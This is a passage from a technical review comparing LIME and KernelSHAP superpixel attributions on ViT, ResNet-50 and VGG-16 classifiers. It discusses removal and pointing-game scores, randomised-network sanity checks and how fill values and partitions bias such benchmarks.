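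Both methods used the same 80 SLIC superpixels. LIME drew 1,000 masks, used its usual cosine kernel and ridge regression, and filled each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's mean colour. KernelSHAP used 2,208 masks and filled hidden superpixels with the mean colour of the whole image.

Two of the measures in the table below compare the map with the outline of the object. One is the share of the total attribution inside the outline, and the other is the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels inside it. The other two measures remove parts of the image, starting with the most important, and average the class's logit over the removal steps. The pixel test stops after removing 20% of the image, and the patch test removes 39-by-39-pixel squares until nothing is left.

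| Network | Method | Attribution inside object | Top 1,000 pixels inside object | Pixel removal (lower is better) | Patch removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LIME | 0.535 | 0.686 | 7.68 | 5.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.823 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.553 | 0.716 | 5.99 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-50 | KernelSHAP | 0.558 | 0.818 | 5.81 | 4.73 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.603 | 0.814 | 12.62 | 5.79 |
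| VGG-16 | KernelSHAP | 0.559 | 0.820 | 12.82 | 6.14 |

KernelSHAP does better on all four measures for the transformer and ResNet-50, although some of the differences are tiny. For VGG-16, LIME does better on three of the four. These results don't support a general claim that either regression is better.

The clearest difference is in the top 1,000 pixels, where KernelSHAP leads by 0.14 on the transformer and 0.10 on ResNet-50. An average superpixel in these images has about 627 pixels, so this measure depends almost entirely on the two highest-ranked superpixels. LIME had fewer than half as many masks as KernelSHAP, and sampling noise in its coefficients could easily put a background region among its top two. The fill is another possible cause, because filling a smooth part of an object with its mean colour hardly changes it. The benchmark can't separate these explanations from the effect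 of the regression.

The removal tests also slightly favour KernelSHAP's settings, because they fill the removed parts with the image's mean colour, as KernelSHAP did when calculating its attributions. LIME's attributions estimate the effect of filling each region with its own mean colour, which these tests don't measure.

All of these scores use the absolute value of the attribution, so a superpixel that strongly lowers the class's score counts as important. The test removes it early, even though removing it should raise the class's score, and so penalises a correct negative attribution from either method.

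On the transformer, KernelSHAP also had the best pointing-game score of all the methods, 0.961 compared with LIME's 0.897. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value lies on the object. But every pixel in the top superpixel shares that value, and the test counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. When *Playing the Network Backward* instead picked one of those pixels at random, KernelSHAP fell below one of the paper's own methods.

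The gap between LIME and KernelSHAP is small compared with the gap between them and methods that use the network's internals. On ResNet-50, KernelSHAP scored 5.81 on pixel removal and LIME 5.99, while one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output score back layer by layer, scored 4.53. Part of the larger gap comes from resolution, since methods that use the network's internals can rank individual pixels, while LIME and KernelSHAP have to remove whole superpixels.

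### What remains when the network is random

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests how much the maps depend on what the network has learned. It replaces the weights of nearly all the layers with random numbers, explains the same images again, and compares the new maps with the originals. If a map reflects the trained network, it should change.

For LIME and KernelSHAP, the correlation between the edges in the trained and randomised networks' maps was about 0.86 to 0.87 on VGG-16 and the transformer, far higher than for any other method. Both maps get their edges from the superpixels, which come from the image alone, so crisp outlines are no evidence about the classifier. On ResNet-50, the randomised network's output no longer depended on the superpixels, so its maps were constant and had no edges to compare.

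The ranking of the pixels changed much more. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.26 for LIME and 0.08 for KernelSHAP on VGG-16, and 0.25 and 0.13 on the transformer. LIME's correlations may be higher because it fills each masked superpixel with that superpixel's mean colour. This changes textured regions more than smooth ones, so textured regions can get larger coefficients whether the network is trained or random. KernelSHAP used one fill colour for the whole image, which would weaken this effect. Running both methods with the same fill would test this explanation.

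### Other tests and a matched comparison

The values that replace deleted pixels in a scoring test can change which attribution method appears best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the test with different replacements, including noise, a single value, local averages and images that keep only part of the original's frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended strongly on the replacement, both on the ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer. A narrow lead for LIME or KernelSHAP under one replacement is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method.

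Planted ground truth avoids this problem, because the experimenter knows which region should matter. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) adds artificial lesions to brain scans and compares the attributions with the lesions' known positions. It finds that LIME and KernelSHAP are particularly sensitive to how a mask becomes an image and how strongly the regression penalises its coefficients. Someone could therefore make either method look better by tuning its settings more carefully than the other's.

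Superpixel maps spread much of their attribution over moderately important regions, and measures that count the whole map penalise this heavily. A doctor who looks only at the strongest regions might not notice this spread. The PatternLocal paper therefore also compares only the superpixels whose importance exceeds 0.9, and there PatternLocal matches the lesions better than LIME does.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) illustrates how much the partition can affect KernelSHAP. It averages insertion and deletion scores over three networks on five datasets, which include photographs, satellite images, galaxies and tissue samples. KernelSHAP did poorly on the more structured images with SLIC superpixels, which *MorphoSHAP* attributes to boundaries that ignore the objects' contours. It also did poorly with Otsu's method, which separates light pixels from dark ones and so produces only two coarse groups. If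 a study used a good partition for LIME and one of these for KernelSHAP, the difference between their results would mostly come from the partitions.

When an image has few superpixels, LIME and KernelSHAP can be compared on exactly the same data. With 11 superpixels and one fixed fill, there are only 2,048 possible masks, fewer than the number of queries KernelSHAP used per image in *Playing the Network Backward*. An experimenter can query the classifier on every mask and fit both regressions to all the results, which eliminates sampling error. Any difference between the two maps must then come from the weights, the penalty or the constraints, and the experimenter can change these one at a time without querying the classifier again.
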